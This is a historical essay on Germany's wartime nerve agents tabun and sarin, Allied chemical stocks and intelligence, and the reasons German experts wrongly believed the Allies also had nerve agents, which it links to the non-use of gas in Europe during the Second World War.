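# Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents, and its part in the non-use of gas in the Second World War

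## Nerve agents and gas preparations in Europe, 1936–1945

Nerve agents block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that muscles need in order to relax, so the muscles fail, including those used for breathing. German chemists discovered the first two made as weapons, tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, and Germany produced tabun in quantity from 1942. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had no nerve-agent weapons during the Second World War. German experts believed, or at least told Hitler they believed, that the Allies also knew of such agents. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without using its nerve agents.

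"Without having used" refers to combat. In the extermination camps the Germans murdered people with carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide, and German doctors tested mustard gas and phosgene, the two main gases left over from the First World War, on concentration camp prisoners. Outside Europe, Japan used gas against China. But the armies that fought each other in Europe from 1939 to 1945 did not wage gas warfare. The nearest they came to it at the outset was an accident on 8 September 1939, when retreating Polish troops blew up a bridge at Jaslo with mustard gas mines that they had mistaken for ordinary explosives. The gas injured fourteen German soldiers, two of them fatally, and German chemical warfare experts investigated.

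### What the poisons do

A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical messenger, acetylcholine. The muscle can relax only once an enzyme, acetylcholinesterase, has broken the messenger down. Each molecule of the enzyme breaks down about 15,000 molecules of acetylcholine a second, according to Břízová and Pitschmann (2023), in *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*. A nerve agent attaches itself to the working part of the enzyme and permanently disables it. Acetylcholine then builds up, and the signal to contract never stops. The victim's pupils shrink to points, saliva and tears run, muscles twitch, the heart slows and seizures begin. Victims who die quickly generally do so because their breathing fails, according to Meyer and Thippeswamy (2025), in *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*. Nerve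 agents are organophosphorus compounds, a large group of carbon and phosphorus compounds that also includes many insecticides.

The older gases, phosgene and mustard gas, act more slowly than nerve agents. Phosgene attacks the lungs, which fill with fluid. Mustard gas, an oily liquid, blisters the skin, eyes and airways, and lingers on the ground for long periods. A gas mask alone is not enough against it, because it also acts through the skin. According to the history of chemical and biological warfare by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a lethal dose of phosgene takes four to twenty-four hours to kill, while a lethal dose of inhaled tabun or sarin takes one to ten minutes. By SIPRI's figures, tabun is about eight times as lethal as phosgene when inhaled, and sarin about thirty times.

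Most generals of the 1930s regarded gas as a weapon for static fronts, partly because gas that disables an enemy the next day is of little help to an attack already under way. Earlier fast-acting poisons, such as hydrogen cyanide, worked in the open only in enormous quantities. Nerve agents were both fast and effective in small amounts. SIPRI judged, probably rightly, that they made gas far less unsuitable for mobile warfare. Nerve agents still depended on the weather, and any army using them still had to protect its own men.

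### From insecticide research to Dyhernfurth

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben in Leverkusen, discovered tabun while studying organophosphorus compounds as possible insecticides. Meyer and Thippeswamy date the discovery to 23 December 1936. After a drop of the new substance spilled, Schrader's pupils narrowed, his head ached and his breathing was restricted. A Reich ordinance of 1935 required IG Farben, the conglomerate that dominated the German chemical industry, to report such findings to the War Office, so the compound passed out of civilian research almost immediately.

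Two years later his team prepared sarin, named with letters from the surnames of the four men credited with discovering it: Schrader, Otto Ambros, Gerhard Ritter and Hans-Jürgen von der Linde. IG Farben again handed over the formula. Army laboratories in Berlin tested sarin and found it ten times as toxic as tabun, according to OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press. SIPRI later put the ratio nearer to four. Germany never managed to produce much sarin. The chemist Richard Kuhn isolated a third nerve agent, soman, in 1944, too late for production on any scale.

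The army, to which IG Farben reported, had been building up its gas research since 1933. It ran three centres with more than a thousand staff in total. The largest was the proving ground at Raubkammer, near Munster. Another, in the old citadel at Spandau in Berlin, was called the Gas Protection Laboratory, although its chemists also worked on new poisons.

Production of tabun began in 1942 at Dyhernfurth (now Brzeg Dolny, Poland), a small town near Breslau. Anorgana, an IG Farben subsidiary, ran the plant, which depended on forced labour from two subcamps of the Gross-Rosen concentration camp. The prisoners were Poles, Jews and Soviet prisoners of war, according to the 45 Aid Society, an association of Holocaust survivors who came to Britain as children. Inmates of the smaller camp filled bombs and shells with tabun, and the SS opened the larger one in 1943 to provide labour for the plant's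 expansion, according to WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland*. The prisoners had poor protection, and many suffered severe damage to their health. Accidents were frequent, and some killed German employees too.

The output figures for tabun agree well. Břízová and Pitschmann give at least 12,000 tons, and Pitschmann's *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* (2014) gives more than 12,000. The scale of later Allied disposal is consistent with these figures. The British were still sinking captured tabun bombs at sea in 1955 and 1956, about 13,000 tons of them according to SIPRI, though that weight includes the bombs as well as the tabun inside.

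Estimates of German sarin output vary widely. Břízová and Pitschmann put it at 60 tons. In an earlier article, Pitschmann wrote only of "a smaller amount" than the tabun, and the lowest estimates in circulation are around half a ton. Meyer and Thippeswamy write that Dyhernfurth produced sarin heavily in 1945. This is hard to believe, if only because Soviet troops had overrun the town by early February, when, as WW2 Aerial Recon Studies recounts, the Wehrmacht mounted a raid to destroy the tabun still stored there. Some of the disagreement may never be resolved, because from the autumn of 1944 German military offices and companies systematically destroyed their records on chemical weapons and gave many orders only by word of mouth. Even the highest credible figure makes sarin a tiny fraction of the total, so for practical purposes the nerve agent that Germany could have used in 1943 or 1944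 was tabun.

### The stocks on each side

Most of the gas in Europe was of the older kinds. SIPRI's main figure for Germany, from an American army evaluation, is about 70,000 tons of all agents. The US Strategic Bombing Survey counted 62,000 tons, possibly before all the data were in. A Soviet commentary claimed 250,000 tons, which is so much higher than the other two figures that it is hard to interpret. If the 70,000 tons include the tabun, nerve agent made up about a sixth of Germany's gas.

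Britain had around 35,000 tons of gas, which SIPRI estimates from the weight of chemical weapons that the British dumped at sea after the war. The United States had only 642 short tons of mustard gas in June 1940, and SIPRI thinks it reasonable to double that figure to allow for other agents. By the end of the war it had made 135,000 tons of gas. No reliable figure exists for the Soviet Union, though German intelligence believed Soviet factories were making at least 8,000 tons a month. Pitschmann estimates that the great powers together stored more than 400,000 tons, two-thirds of it mustard gas and lewisite, a similar blistering agent.

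Tonnage is only a rough guide to what an army could do. Germany kept much of its gas in bulk storage, and it had to be loaded into munitions before it could be used. Later in the war a shortage of shell casings limited this filling. But Germany also had far more manufacturing capacity than it used, with output over the war averaging only 10 to 12 per cent of what the plants could have produced.

The amount of gas a country needed also depended on how it meant to use it. German planners reckoned that 25,000 tons of mustard gas would last about five months if they used it only to reply to an enemy's gas. In 1945, American planners preparing to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu estimated that starting gas warfare would require four times as much as answering it. SIPRI concludes that in 1939 each of the major belligerents suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war, that none of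 them was ready, and that stocks were not large enough to give anyone a real choice until 1941 or 1942. Germany's early lead in tonnage came partly from its planners' belief that they were years behind in quality, because the Treaty of Versailles had hampered German research. They tried to make up for this in quantity. They were wrong about being behind, since Germany already had tabun.

Germany had the most advanced poison gas, but its cities were among the less well defended against a gas attack. Britain had manufactured enough gas masks for its entire population and begun training civilians years before the war. Germany had distributed 28 million masks by the end of 1942, and some 25 million Germans still had no protection in 1945.

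### The Geneva Protocol and the threat of retaliation

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, after gas had put about a million soldiers out of action in the First World War. The states that joined renounced the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of bacteriological methods. They could still make and store these weapons, so Dyhernfurth and its British and American counterparts did not breach the treaty. All the main belligerents except Japan and the United States had ratified it, and in September 1939 Germany and Britain both declared that they would keep to it.

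Many of the states that ratified the Protocol, though not all the major European ones, reserved the right to reply with gas if an enemy used it against them. For those states the Protocol was in practice a promise not to use gas first. Retaliation in kind means answering gas with gas, though not necessarily with the same agent, so a country without nerve agents could still have retaliated in kind against tabun with mustard gas and phosgene. Some officials even saw a retaliatory stockpile as the treaty's means of enforcement.

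The Allies openly threatened retaliation to deter the Axis powers from using gas. In May 1942 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, British bombers would drop gas on military targets all over Germany, "on the largest possible scale". President Franklin Roosevelt promised retaliation in kind against the Axis powers in June 1943. Neither leader mentioned nerve agents, which their countries did not have. But deterrence depends on the harm an opponent expects to suffer if it acts, and SIPRI finds that throughout the war each side's estimates of enemy stocks were well above the real figures.

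### The men around the decision

Adolf Hitler had the final say on whether Germany would use gas. He had been injured by British mustard gas in October 1918, as a soldier on the Western Front, and German officers generally assumed that he disliked the weapon for that reason.

Otto Ambros, one of the four men after whom sarin was named, was the IG Farben chemist and manager who knew most about both synthetic rubber and nerve agents. According to later accounts, he advised Hitler at a conference in May 1943 on whether the Allies also had nerve agents. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him in 1948 for his use of slave labour from the Monowitz camp at Auschwitz.

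Albert Speer became minister of armaments in 1942, which put him in charge of the factories. Much of what is known about the argument over gas in the last year of the war comes from his testimony at Nuremberg and his memoirs. He claimed in court that he had diverted raw materials from the gas plants and tried to talk Hitler out of gas warfare. He was on trial for his life, and this claim could help his defence. He said the advocates of using gas were "always the same three": Robert Ley, a chemist by profession who led the Nazi labour organisation; Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister; and Martin Bormann, who ran the party's central office and controlled access to Hitler.

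After the war, Hermann Ochsner, a general of the German chemical troops, wrote the fullest statement of the professional soldiers' view of why the army had not used gas. He argued that gas would have slowed the German advances of 1939 to 1942 and would later have invited retaliation from enemies who controlled the air.

For about three years Germany had tabun, a nerve agent that killed faster and in smaller doses than anything its enemies possessed. British chemists had studied related compounds, but no Allied army had a nerve agent to use in reply. Germany was losing the war for most of that time, and men close to Hitler were asking him to use tabun, but he did not. Britain and the United States could still have retaliated with some 170,000 tons of older gas between them, so even a German planner who knew that the Allies had no nerve agents would have had reason to hesitate. How much Germany's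 mistaken belief added to that hesitation is disputed.

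## What the Allies had and what they knew

Germans who credited the Allies with nerve agents could have meant that the Allies had them ready for use, that Allied chemists merely knew such poisons existed, or that the Allies could make one soon after seeing a need for it. These beliefs were not equally wrong. An adviser who was wrong on all three points could still have given Hitler sound advice if the Allies could have done comparable harm by other means in response to tabun.

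### No nerve agents in the arsenal

The Allies had no nerve agents ready for use. *History of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a US Army medical history, lists the chemical agents the Americans produced or bought between 1940 and 1945. They included more than 87,000 tons of mustard gas and about 20,000 tons each of phosgene and lewisite. The rest was mostly cyanogen chloride, a relative of hydrogen cyanide, with a little hydrogen cyanide and nitrogen mustard, a newer blistering agent. The list includes no organophosphorus compounds. British and American laboratories made and tested various organophosphorus compounds during the war, but according to SIPRI they never found the nerve agents that Germany had.

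The Americans' actions after the war also suggest that they had no nerve agent of their own during it. Between 1945 and 1947 they shipped home more than 40,000 captured tabun bombs. The US Army adopted sarin as a standard agent only in 1948, and then only partially, and large-scale American production began in the early 1950s.

The evidence for the Soviet Union is more indirect. SIPRI mentions a report that production resumed in September 1946 at Dyhernfurth, which the Soviets then controlled. American intelligence believed that the Soviets had moved a captured German nerve-agent plant to their own country. In both reports the Soviet Union started with German equipment, which would be odd if its chemists already had something as good.

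### DFP, the British relative of tabun

Britain had a weaker relative of tabun. In December 1941 a Cambridge research team directed by McCombie and Saunders began sending secret reports on toxic organophosphorus compounds to the Ministry of Supply, which equipped the British army. The team had sent at least eleven by May 1943. *Alkyl Fluorophosphonates* (McCombie and Saunders, 1946) gave the first public account of the work. Physiologists at a university testing station, among them the Nobel laureate E. D. Adrian, also reported to the ministry.

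The best known of the Cambridge compounds was DFP (diisopropyl fluorophosphate), which blocks acetylcholinesterase, as tabun does. The German chemist Willy Lange had already described this group of compounds in an ordinary scientific journal in 1932, and Bernard Saunders found an efficient way to prepare them. Another public clue came in 1938, when Britain published a patent on one of Gerhard Schrader's early organophosphorus insecticides, though Germany kept his tabun patents secret.

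McCombie and Saunders wrote that their secret reports on the Cambridge work were available to American workers "almost from the inception of the investigations". By early 1942, therefore, British and American scientists knew that an organophosphorus compound could poison people by this route.

Neither country adopted DFP as a standard weapon, probably because it was too weak. According to Hall (2016), in *British Exploitation of German Science and Technology from War to Post-War, 1943-1948*, the British regarded PF-3, their code name for DFP, as obsolescent by April 1945, and tabun was up to ten times more dangerous. If tabun is also about eight times as lethal as phosgene, as SIPRI estimates, then DFP would be roughly as lethal as phosgene. This comparison is crude, since the two figures come from different sources and may not measure the same thing. If it is roughly right, DFP offered the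 Allies little that they could not get from phosgene, which they were already making in bulk.

The Allies also seem to have thought of DFP and its relatives mainly as a threat to eyesight. In early 1945 American officers questioned a chemist who had worked for the Germans in occupied France. They noted that he knew nothing of "eye-affecting gases" other than tear gas, and therefore nothing about "PF". Such compounds do shrink the pupils, so the label was reasonable for a weak one, but it gave little idea of what a strong one could do. After the war doctors tried DFP as a treatment for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles.

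The claim that the Allies "knew of such agents" is partly true. Their chemists knew of the chemical family and how some compounds in it affected the body. They did not know that the family included a compound deadly enough to replace the older gases, or that Germany was producing thousands of tons of one.

### Rumours of a "nerve gas"

The Americans had heard of the weapon by roughly its right name. *Nerve Gas* (1942), a short note in the first issue of the US War Department intelligence bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, mentioned "unconfirmed reports" that the Germans had used a so-called nerve gas in Russia. The issue came out on 18 June 1942, about two months after Dyhernfurth began production. The Chemical Warfare Service, the branch of the US Army responsible for gas, commented that American chemists knew of no agent with these characteristics that it was "practicable to make",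 but that the Service was still investigating because the rumours were so persistent.

The service was right to doubt the story as it stood, because Germany had not used a nerve agent in Russia. The comment about American chemists is harder to explain. By then McCombie and Saunders had sent in four reports on compounds that acted in much this way, and American researchers had access to them. Perhaps the writer had not seen the reports, or had seen them but did not want to hint at a secret British programme in a bulletin meant for officers in general. The comment could also be read as accurate because it said "practicable", and nobody had shown that DFP was worth manufacturing.

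American intelligence had treated the unfamiliar agent as a rumour, but it was much more confident about a German poison of a more familiar kind. In June 1942 the same bulletin, Tactical and Technical Trends, published *New Type of German Vesicant Reported*, which cited mounting evidence that Germany was making a blistering agent other than mustard gas and lewisite. The report came from London. It said the substance was "almost certain" to be of a type that the Germans had been testing for some time, and placed one centre of manufacture in Poland. The substance may have been nitrogen mustard, which Germany did produce, or the report may have been a garbled reference to Dyhernfurth, which was then in German Silesia. The report has too little detail to tell.

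Later reports in the bulletin were no more precise. In May 1943 *German Chemical Warfare Notes* (1943), in Tactical and Technical Trends, relayed a story from "an unofficial German source" about a six-barrelled projector that supposedly fired a "lung destroying" and "uncanny" smoke, and only on Hitler's orders. Germany did have a six-barrelled rocket launcher, and tabun was among the fillings for its rockets. An analyst who already knew about tabun might have suspected a connection, but to anyone else the story must have looked like the usual talk of secret weapons. The editors printed it without comment.

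As the Allied armies advanced, their officers questioned people who had worked under the Germans. *Interviews on Chemical Warfare*, by Cullumbine, Seydel and Munn, reports several such conversations between November 1944 and February 1945. The most useful witness was Moritz Ney, a chemist in Metz who had led a group of chemists testing for poison gas in the area during the occupation. The Germans had sent him to Berlin twice and to Frankfurt once for courses on detecting and analysing gases. Ney was friendly, and the officers found no contradictions in his account. He expected the Germans to rely on the classical gases and nitrogen mustard.

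This testimony was honest but badly misleading. The Germans kept tabun so secret that a man they had trained to identify poison gas had apparently not heard of it. The interviews also show what the Allies were looking for. SIPRI describes Allied thinking about new German gases as complacent, except for a "curious fixation" on a skin irritant called phosgene oxime. The report on Ney mentions phosgene oxime, which he did not believe the Germans would use.

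Another interview shows that Allied knowledge had gaps even where secrecy was not the problem. Professor Bacq of Liège had headed Belgium's medical research on chemical warfare before the German invasion. He had kept working throughout the occupation and had published scores of papers, yet he was not on the British list of Belgian chemical warfare specialists. Lieutenant-Colonel Cullumbine, a British army medical officer, found this "strange" and suggested that somebody read the scientific literature of the liberated countries.

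### Was it arrogance?

One explanation for the failure is that institutional arrogance led British and American intelligence to miss several chances to identify the German programme, because the experts took it for granted that they were ahead in gas. The American comment of June 1942 and the first British opinion of tabun in 1945 both fit this explanation well. The American comment came close to treating what American chemists did not know as impossible.

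But the same governments could also overrate Germany. Hall says the Allies widely assumed that Germany had a large arsenal of biological weapons, far ahead of their own. This was almost completely false, because Hitler had forbidden offensive research and rivalry between departments had crippled what work there was. Britain meanwhile tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1943, according to a timeline published by Dstl, the British defence laboratory. It was preparing for a German biological weapon that did not exist, while overlooking Germany's nerve agents. Hall also finds that the Allies generally saw Nazi Germany as a scientific giant, which is why they were so keen to search its laboratories after the war.

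Any arrogance was therefore probably confined to gas, a field in which British and American experts had a generation of experience. Even without arrogance, their method and German secrecy may be enough to explain why they missed tabun. They matched each new report against a good catalogue of known gases, which did not include tabun. The nearest entry was DFP, which they had already judged to be of little use. With better intelligence work, analysts could have compared the rumours with the Cambridge reports, but they would still have had to guess that a much stronger relative of DFP existed.

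### The shells at Espelkamp

The Allies found tabun by accident on 6 April 1945, when British troops came across truckloads of strangely marked shells in a rail yard at Espelkamp, in north-western Germany. They also found documents and equipment at the Raubkammer proving ground, and more munitions in depots nearby. The British had a procedure for unknown chemical weapons and sent samples straight to Porton Down, the government's chemical defence establishment in Wiltshire.

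According to Hall, the experts there reported that "apart from novelty" the filling had no clear advantage over well-known ones, and they at first rated it about equal to PF-3. They were right to compare tabun with PF-3, which suggests that their experience with DFP helped somewhat. But they had underestimated tabun's strength, as they found out within days.

A team of nineteen, nine of them from Porton, arrived at Raubkammer just over two weeks after the discovery. They stayed six weeks, questioned every available witness and wrote a report of 482 pages. A British group followed in the summer and conducted 26 field trials over three months. German technicians carried out many of the trials while the British watched. Nearly all of this work took place after the weapon was no longer a danger.

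The planners preparing to search German laboratories and factories were already interested in chemical warfare before the shells were found at Espelkamp. It was item 8 on the target list of the Combined Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee, the Anglo-American body in charge of the search, and Cullumbine had gone to Belgium to see Bacq five months before the find. Hall therefore goes too far in writing that the shells were the first sign of any such interest. The Allies were looking for German gas secrets, though not for a new class of poison.

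### How quickly the Allies could have copied tabun

If Germany had used tabun in 1943 or 1944, the first Allied troops exposed to it would have had very little warning. A lethal concentration has almost no smell. The detectors that the US Army described in *Notes on German Chemical Warfare*, a 1942 report in Tactical and Technical Trends, covered mustard gas, lewisite and nitrogen mustard. A kit introduced in 1943 added phosgene and the arsenic-based gases, but had no test for tabun.

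Gas masks would have given some protection to men who put them on in time. SIPRI judges that the best designs of the war were adequate against tabun and related agents. American soldiers landed in Normandy with a new model, the M5. Tests after the war indicated that it might have kept them from inhaling tabun, though protection for the skin was less certain.

An attack would also have given the Allies samples and a powerful reason to study them, both of which they lacked. They would probably have identified the poison quickly. Porton recognised the danger within days in 1945, and by 1943 or 1944 its scientists could have drawn on the Cambridge work. The evidence conflicts, however, on whether the Allies could have made enough tabun to fight with.

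Hall's account suggests that the Allies could have responded quickly. He says the investigation of German weapons put nerve agents into British and American stocks within months of the find at Espelkamp. That is true if captured weapons count, but in 1943 or 1944 the Allies would have had no large captured stocks and would have had to manufacture the agent themselves. After the Americans decided to produce a nerve agent, they did not do so on a large scale until the early 1950s. However, they were at peace for most of that time and the army was shrinking, so the delay is weak evidence of what they could have done in an emergency.

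Germany's own record is another guide to how long the Allies might have needed to produce a nerve agent. The German army received its first sample of tabun in May 1937, set up a small trial plant in 1939 and began full production only in April 1942. The Allies could have saved time by starting from a finished weapon, but Germany had trouble producing sarin even after its experience with tabun. It began building a large sarin factory at Falkenhagen, near the Oder, in September 1943, and the factory was still unfinished when Soviet troops approached in early 1945. Some of the delay was Germany's own doing, because IG Farben, the army and the SS quarrelled over control of the plant, and another factory next door had priority.

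The Americans were better placed to respond quickly. They built new arsenals in Alabama, Arkansas and Colorado during the war, and SIPRI considers them the only Western ally with the spare industrial capacity for a major expansion of gas production. They had decided against making nitrogen mustard, but after learning that Germany was making it, they built a small plant in 1943. It made about 100 tons, supposedly in part to mislead German intelligence. This shows that they could react to a German program, but it is a weak precedent for tabun because American chemists already knew nitrogen mustard well.

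SIPRI points out that expanding an existing gas factory took many months, and the Allies would have had to build a new plant for tabun. A reasonable guess is that they would have needed weeks to identify tabun, some months to make small amounts and perhaps a year or more to make militarily useful amounts. Germany surrendered eleven months after the Normandy landings, so if it had used tabun on the beaches, the Allies might well have produced their own too late to use in reply, unless the attack had considerably prolonged the war.

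The Allies could therefore have copied tabun eventually, as a German planner might have believed, but not in time to retaliate with it in the same campaign.

### Answering with older gas

The Allies could have retaliated with mustard gas and phosgene. By the later part of the war, their bombers could carry these to German cities, where many civilians had no masks. This was the best-founded reason for Germans to fear retaliation, and it did not depend on any Allied work on nerve agents.

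SIPRI judged that Germany was better placed than the Allies to attack cities with gas until about the middle of 1943. It considered Britain perhaps the most vulnerable of all the belligerents to such attacks, despite its supply of masks. But in 1942 Germany had only begun to produce tabun, so it had little to use while the air war still favoured it. By the time it had a large stock, the balance in the air had shifted.

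The older gases could have killed and injured great numbers of civilians, but the Allies had no battlefield equivalent of a tabun attack, because German soldiers had good protection against the gases in the Allied stockpile. Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard served on the committee that considered in 1943 whether the Allies should begin gas warfare. He recalled many years later that they had decided against it mainly because adding gas to the bombing of Germany would not have been decisive, whereas German gas on the Normandy beaches would have been. On that view, Germany could have won a battle by using gas, while the Allies could mostly have punished it afterwards, with much of the harm falling on German civilians.

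## How German experts inferred that their enemies had nerve agents

SIPRI gives the strongest statement of the German belief, writing that Germany "could not believe that the Allies did not possess nerve gases". Its source was the US Army's official history, *The Chemical Warfare Service*, in which Kleber and Birdsell (1966) wrote only that the Germans "apparently believed that the Allies, like themselves, had discovered new gases". SIPRI dropped the "apparently" and changed "new gases" to nerve gases. The Allies did have some new gases, but Kirby, in an article on nerve gas, describes them as mostly extensions of what chemists had learned in the First World War. Britain's "secret weapon", for example, was a variant of mustard gas for spraying from high altitude.

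SIPRI also dates the belief to 1940, when Germany was threatening to invade Britain. It says the Germans were already struggling to build tabun and sarin factories because they wrongly thought their enemies had such weapons, but it gives no reference for this. If the date is right, the Germans formed the belief more than a year before the United States entered the war, and anything they later noticed in American journals could only have confirmed it.

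No German expert sets out his reasons in either book's passage on the belief. The reasons cited come from postwar testimony, interrogation reports and later histories, and they vary a good deal in quality.

### Old papers and published patents

The German experts' best-documented reason for thinking their enemies had nerve agents is that compounds related to tabun had appeared in print. Otto Ambros, the IG Farben chemist who advised Hitler in May 1943, testified at Nuremberg that he had told Hitler the substances had "appeared in patents". The transcript is on the French history website PHDN. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, he also mentioned a 1902 publication.

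An older literature did exist. Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues (2025), in *History of Organophosphorus Compounds*, trace a very close relative of tabun to 1898, when Schall, a German doctoral student, made it and misidentified its structure. His supervisor, Michaelis, corrected the mistake in a 130-page article in 1903. If Ambros had this article in mind, his date was a year off. Chemists had already made TEPP, which also blocks acetylcholinesterase, in 1854. In 1932 Willy Lange and Gerda von Krueger described the poisonous effects of some related compounds. IG Farben itself added to the public record with a British patent on another group of related compounds, which SIPRI's bibliography lists as applied for in July 1935.

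This was weak evidence that anybody else had a nerve agent. Nobody in 1898 or 1903 noticed that Schall's compound was poisonous. Boczkowski and colleagues suggest that he had made too little of it, or that it was less toxic than tabun. TEPP had been known for more than eighty years before German scientists discovered how toxic it was. Germany arrived at tabun thirty-three years after Michaelis's article, through a search for insecticides. A German expert who knew this history had little reason to assume that foreign chemists had read the same papers and seen a weapon in them.

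The patents are even weaker evidence that the Allies had nerve agents. Germany had kept its tabun patents secret, so foreigners could read only the patents on related compounds. Ambros was better placed than almost anyone to know the difference between those compounds and tabun.

The literature was much better evidence that other countries could catch up. Lange's work gave foreign chemists a place to start. According to Boczkowski and colleagues, it inspired the Cambridge team that made DFP in 1941, and in 1942 British chemists made a compound even closer to tabun. Ambros testified he had told Hitler that other countries would "very shortly" be able to imitate the German gases and make more of them. His claim was about latent capability, meaning the ability to produce a weapon within a useful time without yet having it, and it could be true even if no Allied chemist had heard of tabun.

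### The chemists of Kazan

The Germans had a more specific reason to suspect the Soviet Union. SIPRI reports that they felt the Soviets must have developed nerve agents because Kazan, a city on the Volga, had a long-established school of organophosphorus chemistry. Its founder, Aleksandr Arbuzov, had worked out in detail a reaction that Michaelis described in 1898, and it became one of the basic tools of the field. German chemists relied on Arbuzov's type of chemistry in their work on sarin. They must have found it hard to imagine that his pupils had not discovered nerve agents too.

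This was the German inference that came closest to the truth. Boczkowski and colleagues report that Martin Kabachnik, a co-worker of Arbuzov, made sarin in 1944 independently of the Germans and received a Stalin Prize for it in 1946. His work came too late to make the belief true in May 1943, and making a compound in a laboratory is a long way from having a weapon, as the Germans knew from their own trouble with sarin. But a German who said in May 1943 that Soviet chemists might well find a nerve agent within a year or two would have been right.

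The Germans feared Soviet gas more than that of any other enemy, according to SIPRI, and much of this fear had nothing to do with nerve agents. German intelligence reported that Soviet troops were training intensively in gas warfare and were ready to use gas in extreme cold. This was alarming because such cold hardened the rubber of German gas masks and froze the valves. A few weeks after the liberation of Paris in 1944, the French chemist Desmaroux, who had dealt with the Germans during the occupation, told Allied officers that German fears had come to centre on the Russians, "whom they considered to be the best protected" (Beeston, Cross and Driver, *German Chemical Warfare Activities in the Paris Area*, 1944).

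The Germans probably had no intelligence of an actual Soviet nerve agent. SIPRI mentions a report that they told the Japanese of two new Soviet agents, but these were phosgene oxime, the skin irritant that also worried the Allies, and a nitrogen mustard, neither of which is a nerve agent. This is only weak evidence, because the Germans were also hiding tabun from the Japanese and would probably not have mentioned a Soviet equivalent either. *German Poison Gas*, a newspaper report of July 1945, says that the Japanese could attend a monthly meeting with German gas experts in Berlin, but that the Germans showed them only gas masks.

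### Captured masks and French files

SIPRI says the Germans also examined captured Allied gas masks and found unfamiliar additives in the filter charcoal. The Allies were using these because they were preoccupied with hydrogen cyanide, an older poison, but the Germans supposedly concluded that the Allies were interested in a new class of agent unknown to Germany.

Historians often list this among the reasons for the belief in Allied nerve agents, but it explains that belief poorly. The Germans already knew about nerve agents, so a class of agent unknown to them would have been something different. They also had no reason to think that a nerve agent required a new filter. Wing Commander Mills led the Allied team that questioned the staff of the Raubkammer proving ground in the spring of 1945. He reported in *Investigation of Chemical Warfare Installations in the Munsterlager Area, including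 Raubkammer* that the German experts thought the ordinary mask protected against tabun unless the attack came as a surprise.

Mills's report even casts some doubt on whether the Germans misread the charcoal at all. They had designed their own masks largely out of fear of hydrogen cyanide and its relative cyanogen chloride. They made some eight million new filters against hydrogen cyanide, and later treated their own charcoal to protect better against cyanogen chloride. People who had done this would surely have considered that treated charcoal in an enemy mask might serve the same purpose. Perhaps the misreading happened earlier, or in an office that knew less. Mills found that workers at Spandau and Raubkammer were told only what they needed for their jobs, and that all but the most senior knew less about gas warfare than British or American officers of similar rank.

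The Germans paid close attention to what their enemies were doing. Mills lists five sources of their ideas for new agents: their own research, the scientific literature, industry (partly through its patents), the universities and intelligence. He was struck by how much of their research went into following up intelligence about foreign developments "with the greatest tenacity". For instance, they put considerable work into phosgene oxime after hearing that the Russians intended to use it. An organisation that pursued foreign leads this way could easily make too much of an odd filter or a missing article.

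The Germans also had much better evidence than a filter. After the defeat of France in 1940, thirty or forty German scientists copied the French gas warfare records in minute detail and questioned the staff of the main research station. According to Beeston and colleagues, they were most interested in an arsenic-based irritant smoke and the device that produced it, and less so in mustard gas and arsine, a poisonous gas containing arsenic. Their account contains no hint of a nerve agent. The French had reportedly destroyed their British papers before the Germans could get them, so the files could not show what Britain had. But they did show that France, a major chemical power with the same older papers in its libraries, had not found tabun, which should have made the Germans less sure that everyone else had.

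### The missing American articles

The most famous piece of evidence behind the Germans' inference is also the hardest to trace. In SIPRI's version, the Germans noticed that Americans had stopped mentioning work on insecticides in public, and took this as a sign that the United States had discovered nerve agents. SIPRI says the Americans were actually hiding the development of DDT, an insecticide of great military value in places with malaria or typhus. But SIPRI introduces the episode as a story that "has often been quoted", which suggests that it had not verified the story.

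It cites Brown's *Chemical Warfare* (1968), a study by an American army officer of the restraints on gas warfare. Brown was writing more than twenty years after the war, and mainly about how American policy was made between 1919 and 1945, so German reasoning was a side issue for him. Jonathan Tucker's *War of Nerves* (2006), a history of chemical weapons, repeats a version of the story.

The subject said to have gone missing has changed as the story has been retold. In SIPRI's version it was insecticides in general. Larry Elmore, in a newsgroup message quoted in a reply by Sublette (1996), *Secret Weapons of WWII*, attributed the German belief to a security clampdown on research related to DDT, which he called "chemically related" to the nerve agents. AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare*, a popular web account, says that all mention of organophosphorus poisons disappeared from the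 American scientific press at the start of the war, and describes DDT as one of these poisons. The International Churchill Society (2022) suggests that Ambros's advice "may have been" based on American journals ceasing to publish discoveries about nerve gases. The Americans had discovered no nerve agents, so their journals could hardly have stopped publishing such discoveries.

SIPRI does not cite a German document from the war, which would be much better evidence than any of these accounts. The lack of one would be only weak evidence against the story, because the Germans destroyed so many of their records. Mills's team found a mass of papers that had come from Berlin and Spandau, but the most important and recent ones were gone. The story is plausible, since German experts did follow the scientific literature, but it remains an anecdote that SIPRI traces back only to 1968.

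Another objection is that DDT contains no phosphorus and is not closely related to tabun. If American censors had suppressed only work on DDT, a German chemist following organophosphorus compounds would have noticed nothing missing. This objection is serious for Elmore's and AirVectors' versions, but less so for SIPRI's. Germany had found its nerve agents through insecticide research, so a German who knew this might have found any sudden silence about insecticides suspicious.

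The Americans were also keeping their work on phosphorus compounds secret, which gives the story a better basis than DDT does. From 1941, Division 9 of the National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian scientists for war research, studied possible chemical weapons. Boczkowski and colleagues say that it tested about 200 substances and that its work included phosphorus compounds. SIPRI's bibliography lists a whole chapter on these compounds in the division's 1946 summary report. The British did not publish their Cambridge work until 1946 either. If German readers did see a gap in the organophosphorus literature, they could have been right to infer that their enemies were secretly researching these compounds, but wrong about what the research had produced.

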